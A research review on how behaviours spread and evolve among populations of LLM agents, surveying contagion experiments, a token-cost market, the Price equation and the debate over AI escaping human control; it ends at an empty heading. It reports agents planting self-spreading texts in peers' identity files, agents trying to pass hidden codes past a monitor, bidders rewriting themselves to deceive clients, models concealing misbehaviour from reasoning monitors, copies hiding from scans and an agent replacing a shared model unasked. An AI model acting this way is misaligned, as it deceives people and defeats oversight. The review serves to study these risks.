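The number of agents that have already adopted a change also affects whether others adopt it, even when the proportion is the same. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post and asked whether they would share it. Agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

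Baumann and Starnini then ran full simulations with 1,000 agents. In one random network, where agents had five contacts on average, between 6% and 21% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network. A test that changes one agent could therefore show almost no spread, even if the change would spread widely once 200 agents had adopted it. They could predict this tipping point from single agents' responses, but only if they accounted for how many contacts each agent had. Their agents ran on one small model and had no memory of earlier decisions. A self-evolving agent's responses may change, so researchers would have to keep measuring them.

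### Hubs, registries and mixed models

R is an average, so it doesn't show whether a few agents do most of the spreading. In the large simulations of shared files, 53% of the assistants that adopted the change passed it to no one, while the 20% that spread it most accounted for 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. If a researcher places a change in one random agent and it doesn't spread, the reason may be that the agent had few readers.

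In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's position in a network affects its ability to overturn a convention. In their simulations, pairs of agents scored points for choosing the same word and remembered their last five interactions. Once all 10,000 agents had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some of them with agents that always used another. On the network where connections were most unevenly distributed, the median share needed to overturn the convention was 3% when they replaced the most connected agents, 16% when they replaced agents at random, and 35% when they replaced the least connected.

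The layout could even affect which word won. With agents based on GPT-4o, "she" almost always beat "he" when everyone could meet everyone, but "he" won most runs when each agent had only four contacts. Passaro and colleagues used tables of how four older models had responded to each possible memory instead of running live models. This made large populations feasible but left out longer memories and any change to the agents' own files.

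The model also fails for registries, where many agents can get a change from one source. If 10,000 agents see a new skill on its first day and 2% install it, the skill changes 200 agents. If none of them passes it on, R is zero, but the change has reached more agents than many chains would. With checks as weak as EvoMap's, this may happen before anyone has tested the skill. For registries, the number of agents that see and install an item is a more useful measure than R.

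A network whose agents run on different models needs more than one R. Suppose half the agents run on each of two models, and each changed agent passes its change to an average of 0.5 agents on its own model and 0.8 on the other. Testing either model alone would give an R of 0.5, which suggests that the change would die out. In the mixed network, R is 1.3, so the change can spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* uses a table of transmission rates between every pair of models for such cases.

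### Copies that alter as they pass

Huang and colleagues gave a technical product report to an agent playing an engineer. The engineer sent a summary to an agent playing an advertising designer, who sent a draft to an agent playing a product manager. Neither the designer nor the product manager saw the original report. A judge model compared the final advertisement with the report on a scale from 1 (fully accurate) to 10 (invented). Average scores for five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Of the 61 errors, 32 were omissions and 24 were exaggerations. A single agent asked for an advertisement might also have exaggerated, so the experiment doesn't separate errors caused by passing information between agents from those caused by the habits of advertising.

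A change can also keep spreading after it has lost its original meaning. In one chain run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a message about AI rights became a general invitation to treat the next agent as real. In another, a claim about American dominance turned into concern for the computer systems the agents ran on. The agents kept passing these messages on about as often as before. Researchers need to count both the messages that still carry the original idea and all the messages descended from it. If they used only the first count, they would think the idea had died out, and if they used only the second, they would think it was spreading unchanged.

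Code and weights normally pass between agents without such errors, but an exact copy may still behave differently in a new setting. A refund skill written for a shop with high profit margins could do more damage in a shop that barely breaks even.

### When a change failed to spread

Some agents rejected texts that had spread well elsewhere. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Even when the researchers put a text in its identity file, it removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly. General ability didn't fully explain the differences in resistance, because GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

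A short warning about self-spreading ideas made susceptible agents almost immune. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to remove the text from its own files, so resistance can spread too. Having work to do also reduced the spread, mainly because agents focused on their task and forgot to pass the text on.

The texts spread less well when agents met them as posts rather than direct messages. On a local copy of Moltbook, the same search method failed to find a text that spread well. Agents trusted posts less, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and each repost diluted the message. The researchers also examined activity on the real Moltbook and found several attempts to spread ideas this way, but no evidence of great success. This is one of the few checks on agents outside a laboratory, although it covers only public posts and not what agents saved privately.

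Some attempts to spread a change by other routes have also failed. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes an earlier study of coding agents' skill files in which a test through social posts never reached a second hop. In ten runs by Huang and colleagues, two agents never managed to develop a hidden code for passing a number while a third agent blocked any message that contained one. The two agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so a stronger pair might do better.

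### Copying or independent discovery?

Two agents can adopt the same habit without any contact, especially if they run on the same model. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, shows how easily this can look like spread. Three agents running on one DeepSeek model judged one another's answers. After each comparison, software made the agent more likely to use the winning strategy, such as reasoning step by step. Liu measured influence by how far an agent's preferences moved:

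γ = |w(after) − w(before)| / |w(before)|

Here w is the list of weights the agent gives to its strategies, and the vertical bars stand for the length of that list as a vector. Liu combined the values for all pairs into one score, in which 1 means no influence between agents. The score was 1.299 when the evaluators had different preferences written into their prompts and 1.498 when all of them had neutral prompts, so apparent contagion was higher when no preference was planted.

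Liu attributes this to tendencies the agents share through their model. Another problem is that γ can't be negative. Any movement raises it, including random movement, so even agents with no effect on one another would score above 1. Without the neutral run, the first score would have looked like good evidence that planted preferences spread.

Liu also compared layouts and found that preferences faded along a chain but became more concentrated when all three agents were connected. This is weak evidence about the effect of layout, because Liu used a different measure for each layout. For the chain, Liu multiplied several values of γ below one, which always gives a smaller number.

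### A marked-change experiment

Researchers can run a sound experiment by introducing a harmless, recognisable change in one agent and counting how many others adopt it. For delivery agents, the change could be a rule to check the postcode before the street name, with the meaningless label "heron check". Other agents might discover the rule on their own, but they are very unlikely to invent the label, so it helps researchers trace where the change came from. They can tell whether an agent's behaviour has changed by checking whether it follows the rule.

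All agents should start from the same saved version and receive similar tasks. The researchers then randomly assign whole networks to three groups. In this hypothetical example, each network has 50 agents, and the last column gives the average number of agents per network using the rule after 30 days, not counting the agent that received it.

| Rule placed in one agent? | Agents connected? | Agents using the rule |
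|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 |
| No | Yes | 11 |
| Yes | No | 6 |

The six agents that adopted the rule in the unconnected networks found it independently. In the connected networks without a planted rule, contact added about five more adoptions, probably because agents passed on their own discoveries. Planting the rule added another nine. Without the two comparison groups, the researchers might have credited all 20 adoptions to the planted rule. If eight of the 20 agents use the label, those eight almost certainly copied the rule, directly or through others. The other 12 may have discovered the rule or copied it and dropped the label.

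The researchers must check that the unconnected agents really are unconnected. An audit in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* found that one popular tool for testing coding agents put supposedly separate agents on a shared network by default, where one could read another's data. A quick test for such leaks is to write a random string in one agent's environment and try to read it from the others.

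To study layout, the researchers can arrange the 50 agents as a chain or as a hub with 49 spokes. Both have 49 links, so any difference in spread comes from how the links are arranged. The rule should start at the hub in some runs and at a spoke in others. As a further control, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled partners before every interaction while keeping each agent's number of links the same. If reshuffling changes the spread, lasting relationships between particular agents matter, not only how many contacts each agent has. Some runs should also start with five or ten changed agents, in case adoption requires several contacts.

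The researchers should record when each agent first read the rule, saved it, used it in a new session and passed it on. If many agents read the rule but few save it, the low chance of adoption is limiting the spread. If many save it but few use it, the change isn't staying active. The researchers can also use the early records to calculate R directly, as the average number of agents that each adopter changed. They should do this before unchanged agents become scarce, and include adopters that changed no other agents.

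The strength of the conclusions depends on how many networks are tested, because agents in the same network influence each other. Fifty agents in a single network therefore count as one run, and a lucky start could explain the outcome. Runs also need to last long enough to show whether the chain has stopped. In the smaller simulations of shared files, 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended too early to tell. The researchers treated these chains as unfinished, because counting them as failures would have made the change look less able to spread than it was.

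Researchers can use the same rule to test each route separately by switching off the others. They can put the rule in a message, a shared file, or a skill on a private registry. To test the shared model, they can retrain a copy on conversations that use the rule, then load it for a random half of the agents, with every agent's memory empty. These tests measure how one change spreads when agents have no rival version to choose, so they can't show whether it would outcompete others.

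## Testing whether selection is shaping a population of agents

Suppose a chain of shops runs many service agents, each with slightly different instructions. Every month the chain replaces the agents with the worst ratings with copies of the best. After a year, most of its agents may give refunds freely, even though no agent learned to do so or persuaded another. This is selection, because the agents that already gave refunds freely were copied more often. A tester will not find the cause in the agents' memories or messages.

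### Variation, heredity and unequal copying

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by selection. Individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to software.

| Condition | What it looks like among agents | When it is missing |
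|---|---|---|
| Variation | Agents differ in their prompts, memories, skills or models | Every agent runs the same fixed version |
| Heredity | New agents start from a copy of an existing agent's files | Every new agent starts from the developer's default |
| Unequal copying | Owners copy some agents more often because of how they behave | Every agent gets one successor, or owners choose at random |

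Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that deployed agents will meet all three conditions, because their models and prompts differ, new agents inherit text from old ones, and users and developers prefer agents that do their job well. The agents don't have to copy themselves, since their owners can copy them.

The copied item can also be smaller than an agent, such as a skill in a registry. Unequal copying counts as selection for a behaviour only if the behaviour affects how many copies are made. On EvoMap, the few popular items were usually among the oldest, so they may have spread because they came first rather than because they worked better.

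### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to unequal copying and a part due to everything else:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

Here z is any measurable trait of an agent, and w is the number of copies the agent leaves. A bar means a population average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Δz without the bar is the difference between one agent's trait and the average trait of its copies. Cov is the covariance, which is the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z, and E is an average over all parents.

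The covariance part is the selection term. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The other part is the transmission term, which measures how copies differ from their parents. It weights each parent by its number of copies, so a parent with no copies doesn't count.

Take four agents, two of which check their work once per answer and two of which never do.

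| Agent | Checks per answer (z) | Copies (w) | w · z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The covariance is 0.25 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.25. If the copies are exact, the transmission term is zero, and the share of agents that check their work falls from 50% to 25%. If a model instead rewrites each copy's instructions so that every copy makes 0.1 more checks per answer than its parent, the transmission term is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.1, and the average falls by only 0.15, from 0.5 to 0.35. If rewriting added 0.25 checks per answer, the average would stay at 0.5, and a tester who measured only the average would miss strong selection against checking.

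The Price equation is true by definition, and critics have called it a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in another form, which is valuable for what the new form makes visible. He concedes that the equation covers only a single step. To predict later generations, researchers have to add assumptions about who will leave copies next.

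The selection term also doesn't show why some agents left more copies. If each of the four new agents had a parent drawn at random, there would be a 5 in 16 chance (about 31%) that at most one descended from an agent that checks its work. The term would then be −0.25 or lower by chance alone. A tester therefore needs several populations, and a comparison in which behaviour can't affect copying.

### A market whose rules the agents never saw

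*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with such a comparison. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents got the same problem, which was to find the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task.

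The researchers began with a short prompt that described an assistant for an arithmetic service. To create variation, they had the same model rewrite it for each agent, with an instruction to vary the prompt but no indication of what would make it better. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers then applied one of three sets of rules:

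- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, and tokens were free.
- In the token market, each token of output cost one unit, and wrong answers were free.
- In the neutral condition there was no money, and the software removed two agents at random in each round.

In the markets, an agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The software replaced it with a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the neutral condition, every agent was equally likely to be copied.

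Most of the original agents lost money under these payments. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, but the original agents were right only 37% of the time. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, but the original agents used about 309, enough to bankrupt them in five rounds. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Original lineages left, out of 20 |
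|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The changes are visible in the text of the prompts. Late prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. In the token market, one late prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and others included a ban on any reasoning.

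Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market neither rewarded nor penalized it, because this model does arithmetic better when it writes out its steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection didn't create it. Biologists call these correlated traits, meaning that when selection changes one, the other changes too.

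Nobody told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. They got no feedback and had no memory, and the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. The agents therefore couldn't have planned to cut corners. Each agent kept the same prompt for as long as it existed, so none was self-evolving, and a safety test of any single agent would have found no change.

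### Why the neutral condition matters

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where the software chose parents at random. Without the neutral condition, the whole 57-point rise would look like the result of selection. The 29-point rise could be chance, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, since there were only ten runs. It could also mean that the model tends to make prompts longer and more careful when rewriting them, which would be a positive transmission term.

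The fair comparison is between the final rounds, where the accuracy market was 27 points above the neutral condition and the token market was 57 points below it. Selection thus seems to have had a larger effect in the token market than the fall from 37% to 10% suggests, because it may also have counteracted the effect of rewriting. Both differences from the neutral condition were statistically significant, as was the lower token use in the token market. The higher token use in the accuracy market was not significant, so rewriting alone could explain it.

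These subtractions are rough because the amount of rewriting differed between conditions. The neutral condition replaced two agents per round, about as many as the token market, while the accuracy market replaced only 0.74. Prompts in the accuracy market therefore had fewer chances to improve through rewriting, so the 27-point difference may understate the effect of selection there.

The lineage counts also need to be compared with the neutral condition, in which random removal eliminated about two-thirds of the original lineages. Because so many lineages can disappear by chance, selection may not fully explain why all the final agents descended from a single original agent in eight of the ten token-market runs. A tester who finds that most agents in a company descend from a few ancestors should first work out how many lineages would have disappeared by chance.

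Agents can also become alike without any selection when a model rewrites them. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. They counted how many different structures appeared, ignoring details such as whether a program turned left or right. In 87% of 150 runs, fewer than 20 structures appeared, compared with about 143 for a conventional method that replaces random parts of a program.

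The results depended on the wording of the request. A prompt that asked for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 structures, while one that asked for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. Results also differed between models, although Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once in that comparison. Their programs were in a tiny language for moving around a grid, so the figures won't carry over to agents' prompts. Even so, the model and the wording could matter there too, so a neutral condition must use the same model and the same rewriting instruction as the population under test. Otherwise it will measure a different transmission term.

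### What an arithmetic market cannot show

Pilgrim and colleagues designed their experiment to meet Lewontin's conditions, so it can't show how often real markets meet them. Owners in those markets may replace a failing agent with a competitor's product or repair its prompt by hand, and either would weaken heredity. The agents in the experiment also never traded with, talked to or copied one another, whereas agents in a real network might do all three.

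The token market is unusual because customers keep paying for wrong answers, and customers who can check a sum would stop. The result is more relevant to work that customers can't easily check, such as legal research or a summary of a long report. The charge for tokens is realistic, since most companies do pay for them. An experiment that both charged for tokens and fined some of the wrong answers would show how much checking it takes to prevent the collapse. For example, with a fine of 500, checking one answer in ten would cost an agent that is always wrong an average of only 50 units per round, so it would still make a profit if it used fewer than 50 tokens.

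The researchers also knew in advance that longer reasoning helps with arithmetic. Finding correlated traits that nobody expects is harder, and requires measuring many behaviours besides the one that earns money. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and a pilot run helped the researchers choose the settings. A model that could do the sums without writing anything down might stay accurate in the token market.

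### Cooperation over ten generations

Such results are hard to interpret without a neutral condition, as an earlier experiment shows. Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play the Donor Game, in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gains if all donate, but each agent does better by keeping what it has. Donors saw what the recipient had recently given to others, so a generous agent could receive more from later donors.

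After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. Because resources only grow, agents that receive in the last round end up richer whatever their strategy. To avoid selecting partly for a lucky position, the researchers had each generation play twice, so that every agent received in the last round once.

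Three models from 2024 were tested in five runs each. Average resources rose across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three runs. In those runs, the first generation gave away 50–54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This suggests that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial giving to take hold, although five runs are too few to establish this.

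Selection may not explain the rise. In the best Claude run, the survivors were increasingly generous in six generations, which suggests a positive selection term. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may simply have rewritten strategies in different directions. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this, and a run with randomly chosen survivors would have tested it. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic markets, their agents knew that the best half would survive and could plan for it.

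### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

A population can change in a harmful direction without selection. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner based on what the bidders said. Another GPT-4o agent, which could see the private descriptions, counted false claims. After a session, a bidder reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

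When nobody had mentioned deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewrite, and the share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Both figures also rose for the other five models. False claims were already common before the rewrite, when 84–94% of the agents' sessions contained at least one.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means that once everyone follows the strategy, a rare alternative can't spread. Their experiment can't show this, because no agent left more copies than another. If we treat each rewritten agent as the single successor of the original, w is 1 for all of them and the selection term is zero. The average share of deceptive turns across the six models rose from 48% to 63%, and the transmission term accounts for all 15 points.

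The same data can be used to estimate what selection might add. If companies now copied the six rewritten agents in proportion to their win rates, the average share of deceptive turns would rise by only about one more percentage point, because the agents that won most often were not consistently the most deceptive. Six agents on six different models are far too few for a forecast, but the example shows why a tester should work out both terms before choosing a remedy. Here, changing how companies choose agents would do little to reduce deception, while controlling how agents rewrite themselves might reduce it a lot.

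It is also unclear how much of the higher win rate came from deception. Agents told to reflect on honest strategies also won often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. Its false claims appeared in fewer turns, but the auditor counted more of them in total, so it was not bidding honestly. A control in which agents improved their bids while software removed false claims would separate the effect of persuasion from that of deception.

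### Running the test on a working population

For a population already in use, a tester needs to know each agent's parent, how many copies it left, and how it behaved before and after copying. Owners rarely keep all of this, so they should start recording it before they replace any agents. The tester can then calculate both terms of the Price equation for each month and each behaviour of interest.

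To find the causes, the tester can start several populations from the same saved agents and vary the copying rules:

| Parents | Copies | What changes the average behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Best performers | Rewritten | Selection and rewriting together |
| Random | Rewritten | Rewriting, apart from luck |
| Best performers | Exact | Selection, apart from luck |
| Random | Exact | Luck only |

All four groups need the same number of replacements per round. If the population's agents also learn from experience, the tester should let them learn in every group. The transmission term will then include what they learn.

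Even a reliable selection term doesn't show which behaviour causes success. In the token market, inaccurate agents left more copies only because they also used fewer tokens. To separate the effects of accuracy and token use, a tester could give a random half of the agents a calculator, which would let them answer correctly without writing out the steps. If the agents with calculators left as many copies as equally brief agents without them, accuracy itself would not be the cause. The experiment would also suggest a remedy, since a calculator lets agents be accurate without using more tokens.

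### When programs design their successors

In these experiments, a prompt usually resembles the one it came from. A capable AI might instead design a successor that has little in common with itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to this case.

The model represents all possible programs as an infinite branching tree. A program m designs a successor n with probability Q(n, m). People can't control these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power each program's successors get. This amount is the program's fitness, f(m). If y(m, t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then the amount of program n in the next generation is

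y(n, t+1) = Σ Q(n, m) · f(m) · y(m, t)

where the sum runs over all programs m. To get a program's share of the population, we divide its amount by the total.

Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so a population with a fixed set of possible genotypes normally settles into a stable mixture of them. In Harris's tree, each design step can be large and deliberate, and no lineage returns to an earlier program, so there may be no stable mixture for the population to settle into.

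When programs design their successors, average fitness can fall, because the transmission term can be large and negative. Harris gives the simple case of a single line in which every program designs a worse one, so fitness falls towards zero. The result from biology that average fitness can't fall depends on exact copying. If copies are exact and z is fitness itself, the transmission term is zero and the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by its average, which can't be negative. In the example with four agents, exact copying would raise the average number of copies from 1 to 1.5.

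Long-term success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. This is the typical growth of a program's lineage per generation, calculated as the geometric mean of its descendants' average fitness in each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If both start with one unit, after ten generations A's lineage has grown to 3 units and B's to 512, over 99% of the total. Yet A would look better in a test of only the two original programs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is a practical attempt to address this problem by choosing parents based on their descendants' results.

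Fitness rises to the highest level the programs can reach if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only copies itself. Locked copies preserve each success, so a run of bad designs can't erase it. Developers could arrange something similar by reserving part of their computing power for exact copies. Without an upper limit on fitness, a new program can be so successful that it swamps all the earlier locked copies, even though most of its successors are useless.

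High fitness is good for people only if fitness reflects what they want. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of their real capability and their success at deceiving human evaluators. If the two develop independently and the conditions above hold, evolution maximises both. For example, if capability can contribute at most 8 and deception at most 2, average fitness approaches 10, so deception approaches its maximum too. If evaluators reliably caught deceptive programs and cut their funding, deception would lower fitness and the result would change.

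Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic, objective tests, which would remove the benefit of deceiving human judges. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. An objective measure also may not protect accuracy, which collapsed in the token market even though counting tokens is objective.

No data support the theory yet, and it leaves out much of what mattered in earlier experiments. Its programs can't communicate, combine parts of one another's code or change their designs in response to competitors or people. It also assumes that people always decide which programs get computing power, so it can't describe agents that obtain resources for themselves.

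## Judging whether agent evolution could escape human control

Some biologists and AI researchers fear that people will lose control over which AI systems get copied, and that evolution will then produce systems that spread at our expense. Their critics reply that AI systems are like farm animals, which people breed for their own purposes. Both sides accept that natural selection can act on software, but they disagree about who does the selecting and whether that will soon change.

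### The argument for catastrophe

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, set out the modern form of the argument in 2023. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich summarise and then criticise it in *The Selfish Machine?*. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that competition pushes companies and governments to adopt whichever agents work best and to let them make more decisions. He expects the winners to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. Animals mainly help relatives or others that can return the favour, and he doubts that either condition would hold between people and far more capable AI. This outcome could arise without anyone wanting it, because a company that refuses to loosen its control over its agents may lose business to one that does.

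In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels extended the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS. They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and programs spread if they are good at surviving and copying themselves. Cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear under these conditions, even in very simple systems. In Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites.

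Such programs don't need to be intelligent. The press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates animals far more complex than itself. Efficient self-copying software could harm people just by using resources they need.

Szathmáry is known for his work on major evolutionary transitions, which change the unit that evolves. When single cells formed multicellular organisms, for example, selection began to act on whole bodies. Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be another such transition, and Szathmáry warns that it might replace or at least dominate humans. The comparison shows how large the change could be, but it isn't evidence of how likely the change is.

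They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things. Organisms have to wait for useful random mutations, and what an animal learns in its lifetime doesn't enter its genes. An agent can design its own changes and pass on what it has learned. It might also work out which abilities it lacks and find code that supplies them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other species. Designed changes often fail, as most of AIDE²'s did, but random edits to working code would probably fail much more often.

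Attempts to control such a population could make it harder to control. Suppose 10 of 1,000 copies of a program can hide from a scan, and the scan deletes 99% of the rest. About 10 ordinary copies survive, so the share that can hide rises from 1% to about 50%. If the survivors copy themselves, the next scan will be much less effective. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. Müller and colleagues therefore want AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control.

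### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that these conditions don't predict selfishness, since both wild animals and domestic dogs meet them. In the wild, animals that look after themselves usually leave more young. But dog owners often kill dogs that attack people or keep them from breeding, so selection has made many breeds gentle and obedient. AI companies, customers and regulators also tend to prefer helpful, obedient systems, so selection can favour docility while people control which systems reproduce.

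Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, because selection would then favour whatever kept a system running.

Boudry restated the case in a PNAS commentary in July 2026, arguing that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close this danger was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that uncertainty is no reason to wait when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged air pollution from fossil fuels. But he endorses Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the two sides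 disagree mainly about how close current AI development is to an ecosystem scenario.

### Who does the copying?

Müller and colleagues argue that people have already lost central control of some AI systems. Anyone can copy and modify a model with open weights, and many users decide which versions spread. They say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", in a passage quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different tastes bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan. Varied tastes may even make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same selfish traits.

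He is right that selection by many people isn't blind, but many separate breeders can't provide the absolute control that Müller and colleagues want. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that open-weights AI is outside centralised control by design. To stop a harmful version, everyone who has a copy would need to cooperate.

The evidence also depends on what is being copied. People still make most decisions about which models to release. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues cite as a step towards an ecosystem, people chose the benchmarks and the rules for picking parents. People have less control over skills, which Hermes can pass between agents automatically. Irregular's coding agent also replaced a shared model without being asked. These cases show that copying can happen without a human decision, but not that selection is making agents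 better at spreading.

Better records could settle the question. Rana and Singh (2026) propose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that developers of high-impact agents track the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and modified models. Developers would also check whether a system can create new instances, pass on changes, generate variation and reach outside resources, and whether it faces selection. If these records showed agents copying themselves for several generations without human approval, and the best self-copiers becoming more common, the domestication argument would no longer fit. The argument would gain support if the records traced almost every copy to a person who could have refused it.

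### Is a market a breeder?

A company may select its agents for obedience, but Müller and colleagues point out that others later select them for different traits. A social media platform may prefer agents that hold people's attention, and a criminal may prefer ones that evade filters. Boudry doesn't count this as blind evolution, because people still choose the traits they want. He compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, which is harmful but deliberate.

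This works for traits that buyers or sellers choose on purpose, but less well for side effects. In the token market described earlier, accuracy collapsed even though the rules didn't reward wrong answers. Human buyers could produce a similar result if they chose the cheapest agents and couldn't check the work.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But a customer may never learn that an agent skipped a check, whereas a plane crash is public. They acknowledge that AI is also harder to regulate because it has many more uses and its workings are obscure. Market choice is therefore most like breeding when buyers can see the relevant trait and have a reason to care about it.

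Even so, a market that produces careless agents hasn't necessarily produced selfish ones. Researchers could test for selfishness by letting customers choose among agents for many generations and measuring how often the agents resist being shut down. They would also need a comparison group in which software picked each generation's parents at random. If resistance rose only among the agents that customers chose, that would support Hendrycks. The results would favour Boudry and Friederich if resistance didn't rise even when customers couldn't see how agents responded to shutdown.

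### Does selecting for usefulness also select for deception?

Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't help the animals escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues argue that this narrows the advantage people need to stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs play far better than the best humans but haven't become harder to control. However, a chess program only has to win games, while a useful agent may have to persuade people, use computers and predict how someone will judge its work, and these abilities could help it deceive.

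There are good reasons not to assume that a capable model wants to survive. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models lack the drives of living things because they don't have to keep themselves alive. Boudry and Friederich add that an agent would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it were already selfish, so the argument from deception risks being circular. But deception can evolve without motives if it helps the deceiver leave more copies, as it did in moths whose wing patterns fool predators.

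Boudry accepts this, but says a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. He argues that companies currently work against this by retraining models that appear to deceive. Retraining can backfire, though. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour rather than stop it.

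Breeders can also miss a rare failure, because they mostly judge an AI system by its behaviour. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks. It has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without such a failure, but if people use it for a million tasks a day, they should expect ten failures daily. Boudry replies, correctly, that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics, but a failed crop variety couldn't act in millions of places at once, as an AI agent could.

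The bidding experiment described earlier comes close to the test Boudry wants, but successful bidders weren't copied more than others. Researchers could repeat it, making more copies of the agents that win more contracts, and use a hidden audit to count false claims. If deception rose faster than in a group with randomly chosen parents, and this happened with several different models, selection for usefulness would be a likely cause. If bidders became more successful without becoming more deceptive, Boudry's position would be stronger.

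### Could escaped software persist?

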